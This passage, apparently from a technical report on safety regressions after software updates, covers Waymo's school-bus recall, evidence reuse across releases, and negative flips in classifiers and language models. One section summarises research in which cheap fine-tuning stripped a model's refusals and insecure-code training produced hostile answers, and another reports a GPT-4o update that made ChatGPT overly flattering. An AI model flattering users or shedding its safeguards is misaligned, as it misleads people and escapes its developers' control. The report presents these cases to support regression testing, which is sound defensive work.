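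The hotfix reversed the software's earlier priorities, so that staying still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm now comes before clearing the way for other vehicles. This rule should hold even if a later release changes the predictions again, but it works only when the car recognises the lights or the arm.

### Violations after the fix

Most of the evidence comes from the Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district counted five violations after that letter, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that district officials also pointed to at least three violations after 17 November,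 which may overlap with those five.

| Violations in Austin | Known circumstances | Bearing on the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five after the letter of 5 November | Installation continued until 17 November | Some of the cars may still have had the old software |
| At least three after 17 November | Every recalled car had the new software | Either the fix was incomplete or there was another fault |
| 19 December | A car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross | The same two possibilities |
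| 12 January | A remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer | A different cause, at least in part |
| 14 January | The bus was on a special-needs route | Unknown |

The 12 January event is the best documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was facing it on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistants, who advise its cars. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

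The hotfix could not have prevented this. It controls how the car behaves once the software has determined that the signals are active, and here the software relied on a person to determine that. The event still reveals a design weakness, because one wrong answer was enough to set a correctly stopped car moving. Waymo could, for example, require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that its own cameras classify as a possible school bus. For assurance purposes, remote assistants are part of the configuration. Their training, the wording of the question and the video quality can all change without a software release, and any of these changes can invalidate a safety claim.

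The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, since NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The article also reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests with school buses to learn more about their lighting patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was a problem in itself.

Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and at least one apparently came before the August release. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was old, Waymo should have found it earlier. If it was new, he argues, the safe miles driven before it belonged to different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. The recall report supports the view that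 the main fault was new, but Atlanta's count suggests that some of the behaviour was older.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

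The fix could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and the period since then has been much longer. If there had been 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 school weeks, the weekly rate would have halved even though most incidents came after the fix.

Austin's own figures show that the violations continued, but they also leave it unclear whether the fix reduced them. At least six of the city's 23 violations came after 17 November: three that officials pointed to, plus one in December and two in January. Assuming about 13 school weeks before that date and seven after it, the rate fell from at most 1.3 a week to at least 0.9. If the fix had done nothing, a split of 17 and 6, or one more favourable to the fix, would still occur about one time in four.

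In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to report how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software and hardware version was running in each incident, and when the car had called for remote assistance. With this data, investigators could calculate each release's failure rate per encounter and exclude cases in which a remote worker gave the car the wrong answer.

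The same data would help resolve a dispute over whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Peña was confident that they are, but Koopman roughly calculated that their record of violations was perhaps ten times worse. Austin reported thousands of violations in the same school year, nearly all by human drivers, but human drivers also meet far more buses. Waymo's national mileage is a poor basis for comparison too, because most of its recorded violations come from a city with cameras on its buses, and similar events elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

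### Restricting where the cars may drive

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would. Waymo declined because it considered its recent software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause of 90 minutes each school-day morning and afternoon would have taken up 15 hours a week, or 9 percent of the time, though probably a larger share of ride demand. Koopman mentions other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

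Waymo acted differently in two recalls in 2026, when it had no software remedy ready. On 20 April an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. On the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent one in May.

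The second recall concerned closed freeway work zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June, more than five weeks after the second restriction began.

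Waymo gave two possible causes for the May events: failing to recognise the work zone, and giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim also overrode a more important one. The April measures evidently did not cover this second cause, a common risk when a company lifts a restriction after fixing only the cause it has found.

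A software fix replaces configuration c with c′, so the company has to renew much of the evidence. A restriction leaves c alone and shrinks the operating domain D to one where the old evidence still applies. That makes it fast, especially for a company that owns all its cars and is in constant contact with them. But the company has to know when a car is about to leave the smaller domain, and a weather forecast can warn it of a storm but not of a burst water main.

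A restriction can also shift driving to places where the cars do worse. If a fleet makes serious errors more often per mile on city streets than on freeways, keeping it off freeways raises its average error rate, as extra night driving did for the hypothetical pedestrian detector.

### How few miles each release collects

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars have no fatal crashes, the calculation used earlier for ghost braking gives a distance of 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

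At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive the required distance. It could drive only 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the releases of 20 August and 5 November. Even a fleet that drove ten times as far each week would need almost 14 weeks.

| Miles without a fatal crash | Highest death rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
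| 22 million (one gap between releases) | 13.6 |
| 100 million (Waymo's total by July 2025) | 3.0 |
| 275 million | 1.09 |

The second row assumes that none of those 100 million miles included a fatal crash and that all of them count equally, although Waymo drove them with many releases. If only the newest release's miles count, the evidence never gets much stronger than in the first row.

Common failures are far easier to test for than rare ones. If the fleet received one citation for passing a stopped school bus every 1.2 million miles, then 3.6 million term-time miles without a citation would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. The fleet drove that far in less than two weeks.

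### When earlier miles may count

For some years Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have worked on conservative Bayesian inference, a middle course between wastefully discarding all the old miles after every update and recklessly counting them all in full. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify so much detail, so the conservative method requires only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then finds the lowest confidence given by any set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

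*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an early result in this line of work that treated a new system in an old environment and an old system in a new environment as versions of the same problem. In both cases, the assessor needs reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

The exact form of this belief matters. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that a new release is at least as safe as the old one, more safe miles with the old release ought to raise confidence in the new one, but in the model they can eventually lower it. The 10 percent chance that the new release is worse may lie entirely in cases where the old one is very safe, and more safe miles make those cases more likely.

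Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement". The assessor must believe with probability φ that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and ε a much lower rate that the assessor thinks the system may well achieve. If the old version has an almost unlimited record without failures and the new one has driven n miles without any, confidence that the new one meets p is at least

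φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Before the new version has driven, n is zero and the formula gives φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Even an endless safe record for the old version cannot raise the assessor's confidence in the new version above φ at that point.

For example, let φ be 90 percent, p the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε a tenth of p. After 22 million miles without a death, confidence is 91.8 percent. It reaches 95 percent after about 76 million such miles, compared with 275 million for a release without a history. The reduction depends on φ, and an assessor who sets φ at 95 percent needs no new miles to reach that confidence.

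A high φ is easiest to defend when the change can only remove failures. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car but cannot make it go, then, barring design mistakes, the new version fails only where the old one also failed. Waymo's August release, by contrast, caused negative flips around school buses, so nobody could have derived a high φ from its design. An assessor could instead estimate φ from past releases. If 3 of the last 40 had made some important hazard more frequent, φ would be about 0.93 at best. The assessor would also have to estimate φ separately for each hazard, because a release can reduce crashes overall and still be worse around school buses.

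The method also assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate within each version, and the formula above applies only if neither version has failed. The no-failure condition no longer held for passing stopped school buses after 22 September 2025.

Evidence that a car is safe can become weaker when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and must now be shown to be safe there in summer. In their numerical example, difficult scenes make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so they set the probability that summer is no worse than winter at 0.9. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 such summer scenarios, and beyond a certain point more winter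 driving adds almost no evidence. They leave software changes for future work.

Their example has a counterpart at Waymo, which passed 100 million miles in July, when most American schools are closed. Summer traffic may be easier than autumn traffic by most measures, but it includes few school buses, so summer miles provide almost no evidence of how the cars behave around them.

### Rolling out a release in stages

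If a company can't show that a new release is safe before putting it into use, it can at least limit how many people are exposed while it gathers evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyses this approach, in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger one. Aviation offers a precedent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that there might be about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already flown more than 62 million times. The tests cannot support a claim about all those flights, but they may support one about the few aircraft that fly in the first six months, and experience from those months can then support the next claim.

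A simple case shows how large the steps can be. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a release has no new serious fault, but don't know how often such a fault would appear. After a first stage without failures, the chance that a second stage of the same length will also have none is at least 97.4 percent. If the second stage is ten times as long, that minimum drops to 92.7 percent. The worst case is a fault of moderate frequency, because a common one would have appeared in the first stage and a very rare one would probably stay hidden in the second.

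Waymo introduces releases gradually. About four weeks passed between the date of the August release and its broad deployment, but the first known violation came after broad deployment. The early stage probably covered too few miles to reveal the fault. If 5 percent of the fleet had run the release for three weeks, it would have covered 300,000 miles. At one recorded violation per 1.2 million miles, the chance of seeing at least one would have been 22 percent. To catch such a fault, a company needs a longer first stage, or one that deliberately sends cars past many school buses with a safety driver on board.

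Both staged rollout and the reuse of old miles depend on detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records that count failures but omit their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In the paper's model of good practice, a car logs each safety decision with the software version, the conditions and the sensor data needed to judge it later. For a stopped school bus, the log would also have to show whether the software or a remote assistant had decided that the car could go.

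## Experiments on replacing one model version with another

A regression can take weeks to show up on public roads, as it did when Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. But researchers who have both versions of a model can run them on the same recorded inputs and list every answer that changed. They measure regressions with the negative flip rate, the share of all test inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong.

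Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Its replacement fixes 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, and the negative flip rate is 3 percent. Some researchers divide instead by the number of answers the old model got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3 percent. The gain in accuracy depends only on the number of fixes minus the number of new errors, so 20 fixes and no new errors would have produced the same two-point gain.

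### Testing the changed cases

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 920 cases on which the two models agree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the other 80 fixes and breaks. If the models were equally accurate, each of these cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then occur about 3 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. An analyst who treated the results as two separate samples of 1,000 would get 12 percent and might conclude that nothing had changed.

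A test set can still be too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of cases needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level. If d is the share of changed cases and δ the difference in accuracy, the number is about 7.85(d − δ²)/δ². With d = 0.08 and δ = 0.02, that is roughly 1,560 cases, so detecting the difference with 1,000 took a little luck. Kotawala applied the formula to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to detect reliably even with that many questions.

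A real overall gain can also hide a loss where it matters most. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases show pedestrians at night.

| Cases | Number | Old model right | Fixes | Breaks | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | 100 | 95 | 2 | 12 | 85 |
| Everything else | 900 | 805 | 48 | 18 | 835 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 30 | 920 |

A new model can be better overall but miss three times as many pedestrians at night. If the night cases included 12 breaks (cases only the old model got right) and 2 fixes (cases only the new model got right), McNemar's test on those cases alone would catch the loss, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1.3 percent of the time. But if the test set had only 25 night cases, with three breaks and no fixes, chance would produce a split that uneven 25 percent of the time. The test can't reach the 5 percent level with fewer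 than six changed cases, even if all of them are breaks, so "no significant loss" on a small subset means very little. A non-inferiority test is safer because a new model will usually fail it if there are too few cases.

### Training a model not to make new errors

Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals. They found that flips occur even when an update doesn't improve accuracy. Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting values, were both 78.3 percent accurate but differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. Replacing one with the other would turn about 5.2 percent of the answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Even an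 update from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 had a negative flip rate of about 3 percent.

Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. For each training image, the penalty is

[α + β · 1(old model right)] × D,

where D measures how far the new model's scores for the categories are from the old model's, and 1(old model right) equals 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The α term pulls the new model towards the old one on every image. The β term pulls harder where the old model was right. With β = 0 this is ordinary distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, including its mistakes.

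Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Averaging cancels much of the randomness of each training run, so two ensembles disagree less than two single networks. The table shows their ImageNet results when they trained a small network, ResNet-18, a second time.

| Method | Error rate of new model | Negative flip rate | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|
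| No special training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Ensembles did best on both measures, but they need about sixteen times the computing power at every use, and the old model has to be an ensemble too. Few cars or drones have that much spare computing power. Focal distillation needs no extra computing power in use, but its weights must be chosen carefully. At β = 20, the error rate rose to 33.6 percent and the flip rate to 6.9 percent, both worse than with no special training.

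The trade-off is clearer when the new model is supposed to be better. In an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 4.4 points without special training and by 3.9 points with focal distillation, which reduced negative flips (new errors on images the old model got right) from 4.9 to 2.9 percent. The gain in accuracy equals corrected errors minus new ones, so corrections must have fallen from about 9.3 to 6.8 percent. Per 100 images, the method avoided 2 new errors but lost 2.5 corrections. That could be a good trade for a device whose users have learned to work around its old errors, but a bad one if those errors were fatal.

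Later work tried to reduce these drawbacks. *ELODI* (2022) trains a single network to imitate an ensemble, aiming for the ensemble's low flip rate with only one model to run. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new categories, which crowd the old ones and shift the boundaries between them. In their tests on ImageNet, such an update turned 9.2 percent of the answers on the old categories from right to wrong without special training, 8.1 percent with one form of focal distillation and 7.6 percent with ELODI. Their method reduced this to 6.1 percent with no loss of overall accuracy. It raises the new categories' scores during training and removes the increase when the model goes into use, so the boundaries end up further from the old categories. It also needs a second, independently trained new model to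 learn from, which roughly doubles the training work.

None of these methods brings the rate to zero. Another approach restricts what the update can do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a model for questions about images that keeps its existing answers and learns only when to withhold them. Its developers set the threshold to limit how many correct answers are lost. Such an update can't introduce a new wrong answer, though it can make the system less useful.

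An update can make a model less robust, as well as less accurate, on particular inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also counts inputs on which the old model withstood deliberate manipulation and the new one does not. An ordinary test set would miss these because both models classify the unmanipulated input correctly.

### Language models change many answers for small gains

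*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with the flip rate recalculated as a share of all questions.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate | Share of old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
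| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 12.2% | 29% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 9.2% | 29% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 7.8% | 28% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 9.1% | 27% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 7.2% | 25% |

After every update, the new model got wrong between about 25 and 29 percent of the questions the old model had answered correctly, however much the average improved. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. The questions have up to ten options, and the older Qwen model got 41.5 percent right. If it knew 35 percent of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have guessed another 6.5 percent correctly, so guessing could explain at most about half of the right answers lost in its update. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where guessing hardly helps, the same update turned only about 2.4 percent of the answers from right to wrong. But on a harder maths test, the updated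 Mistral model got wrong 248 of the 449 questions the old one had answered correctly, although accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so chance can also change their answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted only changes too large to be sampling noise. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0 percent of questions reliably better and 10.3 percent reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 percent better and 12.7 percent worse. Both improved in economics and psychology, but Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, so a law firm that upgraded Qwen because of its better average would have been worse off.

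Cacioli's check against chance supports the Llama result more firmly than the Qwen result. When he shuffled the version labels at random, he often got as many declines as he had observed for Qwen, but not as many as for Llama. He also found that asking each Llama question only once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Asking three times would have been enough for a dependable comparison.

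If developers could predict which inputs will flip, they could send those to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer and a large difference between the two models' probabilities, and none worked best everywhere. On multiple-choice questions the old model had got right, confidence was lower for a flipped answer than for an unflipped one 82 to 85 percent of the time. But developers can't tell which questions those are once the system is in use, and without that restriction the figure fell to about 60 percent, where chance is 50. Of three trials that sent the riskiest tenth of inputs to the old model, only one clearly improved accuracy, by 1.8 points. The old model also has to stay installed, and a small device may not have enough memory for it.

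Answers can flip even when the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips that occur when developers replace only the retriever, the component that finds the documents a system uses.

### When the user has learned the old model's mistakes

A person who works with a model learns when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. An update then raises the software's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, but the remaining errors concern elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know this.

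To measure this effect, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin labelled each of 150 objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. Marvin began with 80 percent accuracy, so players who accepted every label would break even (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

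Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some players, Marvin now mislabelled only a subset of the objects it had mislabelled before, such as small blue squares, and these players earned more. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. Those players did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

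The stakes in the game explain the result. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and could earn at most 3.4 after it, a gain of 0.2 cents. If all the errors after the update fall on objects the player trusts Marvin to judge, and the player doesn't notice, the player still rejects the old 20 percent and accepts the other 80 percent, including the 15 percent of all objects that Marvin now gets wrong. Average earnings then drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object, a loss of 3 cents.

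A game with made-up objects is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for radiologists or drivers, who have their own expertise. The game may also understate the problem, because players learned after every object whether Marvin had been right, while a doctor might not find out for months, or ever.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining preserves the behaviour that users rely on. To predict deaths in hospital, they trained a simple model on data from 200 patients and a better one on data from 5,000. The better model was right on only 40 percent of the cases the first got right, though this is an extreme case because the first training set was so small. When they added a penalty for new errors, they could usually regain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant losing much more.

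Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, adapted the idea to hospital models that rank patients by risk. Doctors often use such rankings without a fixed cut-off, so a prediction for a single patient can't be marked right or wrong. The researchers instead used pairs of patients in which one died and one survived. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who died the higher risk. Compatibility is the share of pairs the old model ranks correctly that the new model also ranks correctly.

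The experiment used the records of 8,577 intensive care patients, with 1,000 for training the old model, 5,000 for training the new one and the rest for testing, and was repeated 40 times. Ordinary retraining gave a compatibility of 0.947. Training that also penalised newly misranked pairs gave 0.966, removing about a third of the new ranking errors. The share of all pairs ranked correctly fell by 0.009, which was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval included a loss of up to 0.030. No clinicians took part, so it is unknown whether doctors would notice the difference or make better decisions because of it.

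An update can also mislead a user without making any new errors. *Is a score enough?* gives the hypothetical example of breast cancer software that scores images from 0 to 5 and becomes less cautious after an update. A 3 no longer means what it did, and a radiologist who doesn't know about the update may misread both new scores and comparisons with last year's. Release notes that explain the change would help more than retraining.

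### Fewer bits, new chips and new libraries

Engineers can change a model's answers without retraining it, for example by compressing it, as the Navy does for its mine-hunting drones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) measured how many answers flipped between right and wrong when compression cut the numbers in a model from 16 bits to 8 or 4. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that averages hide these flips because the flip rate is the sum of fixes (wrong to right) and breaks (right to wrong), while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. The last column shows the breaks, calculated from the flip rate and the change in accuracy.

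| Model and test | Bits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that flipped | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R+, school maths | 8 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Cohere Command R+, school maths | 4 | 69.5% | 50.3% | 31.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 8 | 54.6% | 54.3% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 4 | 54.6% | 52.5% | 18.5% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 8 | 82.2% | 81.9% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
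| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 4 | 82.2% | 81.0% | 4.3% | 2.7% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where accuracy was identical to three decimal places even though one answer in eight flipped. Maths answers probably flip more often than trivia answers because they involve many steps, and an error in any step can make the answer wrong. These models are now old and compression methods have improved, but in any model, flips from right to wrong can be offset by flips from wrong to right, leaving accuracy unchanged.

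A new chip, compiler or numerical library can slightly change a model's scores even when the number of bits stays the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result, and chips and libraries split long sums in different ways. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

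The differences are usually tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied how many requests a computer processed together. For one 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the probability of the most likely next word typically varied by about 0.35 percentage points with a coarse 16-bit number format and 0.05 points with a finer one. Such a shift changes the chosen word only if two words are almost tied, and a changed word often leaves the final answer correct. But a change is more likely to occur somewhere in a long output. If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would have a 39 percent chance of diverging.

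*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) ran one set of weights on two generations of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H100, and in three number formats. Average scores concealed differences between individual answers. The sensible test for a fielded system is therefore to compare its outputs on the old and new hardware directly. DEKA made a similar comparison of two insulin controllers, and engineers traced every discrepancy. Tracing every discrepancy is feasible for a detector that makes one short calculation per image, because its outputs should change only in borderline cases.

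Sometimes engineers can't reproduce the original environment. Scotland's health service uses a model called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that researchers built version 4 in a secure data centre and could not take the trained model out because it might have leaked patient information. They had to retrain it elsewhere, with different computers and software packages. They confirmed that the input data matched exactly, then compared the two models' overall performance and calibration. Those checks are reasonable but would not show which patients had moved from high to low risk. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends recording the data and software dependencies behind every clinical release, which at least lets engineers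 investigate such differences later.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Companies often adapt a general language model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The original developer will have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters and can weaken those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

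Fine-tuning can have side effects beyond lost refusals. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

Compression can have a similar effect. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which compression destroyed a model's safety training but hardly changed the usual measures of accuracy. In all these cases, the model would pass a test of the new task. Someone has to keep a separate set of dangerous requests, run it on both versions and count the requests that the old version refused but the new one complies with, which are also negative flips.

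### Models that a vendor replaces

A company that uses a model over the internet may not control when the model changes. Cacioli cites an early measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell between March and June 2023 from 84 to 51 percent, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question.

A vendor's own tests can miss a regression. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its standard evaluations and small-scale trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. As in the example of pedestrians at night, the averages improved while a subset that nobody had measured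 got worse.

When a vendor retires a model, its customers lose the option of going back to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it there again in February 2026. A business that built a product on a retired model can also lose the evidence supporting that product. Khan and Saeed use a hypothetical symptom checker to show how much work is needed when a vendor retrains the underlying model. They would have the checker's provider test the new version on unseen cases and on subgroups of patients, compare the results with a baseline recorded before the change, and look for regressions on the most dangerous conditions.

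Before the old model is withdrawn, a customer needs to store its answers to a fixed set of questions, ideally several answers to each, as a baseline for a later paired test. Running the same questions every day can also reveal an unannounced change. If a replacement altered 10 percent of the answers, a set of 50 questions would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered answer, but a single changed answer could also be due to random variation. Most of Sheng and Lu's warning signs require access to a model's internal calculations, which vendors of closed models don't provide, so they are of little help to these vendors' customers.

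### From benchmarks to fielded systems

The flip rates measured in laboratories don't apply directly to a car or a weapon. A negative flip is an error by the new model, so the flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 can't have the 6 percent flip rate of an image classifier that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

The share of a new model's errors that the old model did not make might be a better guide, but it varies widely. It was about 21 percent when Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, 22 percent for the newest Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, and more than a third for the same Qwen model on school maths. For Fibresolve, the lung software whose second version kept the first version's network and added another, it was 2 errors out of 72. If a fifth of the pedestrian detector's misses were new, there would be one negative flip per 50,000 encounters,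 and the maker would need about 150,000 recorded encounters to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Few benchmarks are that large, and none contains the rare sights of a particular operating domain in realistic proportions.

A flip may also matter less or more in a complete system than in a benchmark. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive images, and the car may also have radar, so one wrong image needn't affect the brakes. But a car that starts mistaking a poster for a pedestrian after an update may brake for it on every commute, while a benchmark counts each image only once.

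Where the flips occur therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. Thirty breaks scattered across 1,000 unrelated images might never combine to cause an accident, but if they all involved elderly patients, or a type of mine found in one strait, they would make the system unsafe for that use even if its average improved. To find such clusters, a maker has to label its recordings by situation, keep enough examples of each dangerous situation, and run both the new release and the old one on those examples at every update.

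## Reusing proofs and safety arguments after a change

Running an old and a new release on the same recordings can reveal regressions only in the recorded scenes. A mathematical proof can cover every input within a range, but a proof about a neural network applies only to one exact set of weights. Even a small update therefore voids the proof and weakens any safety argument that relies on it. Researchers have developed tools intended to redo only the parts of a proof or argument that a change has invalidated.

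### A collision-avoidance table compressed into 45 networks

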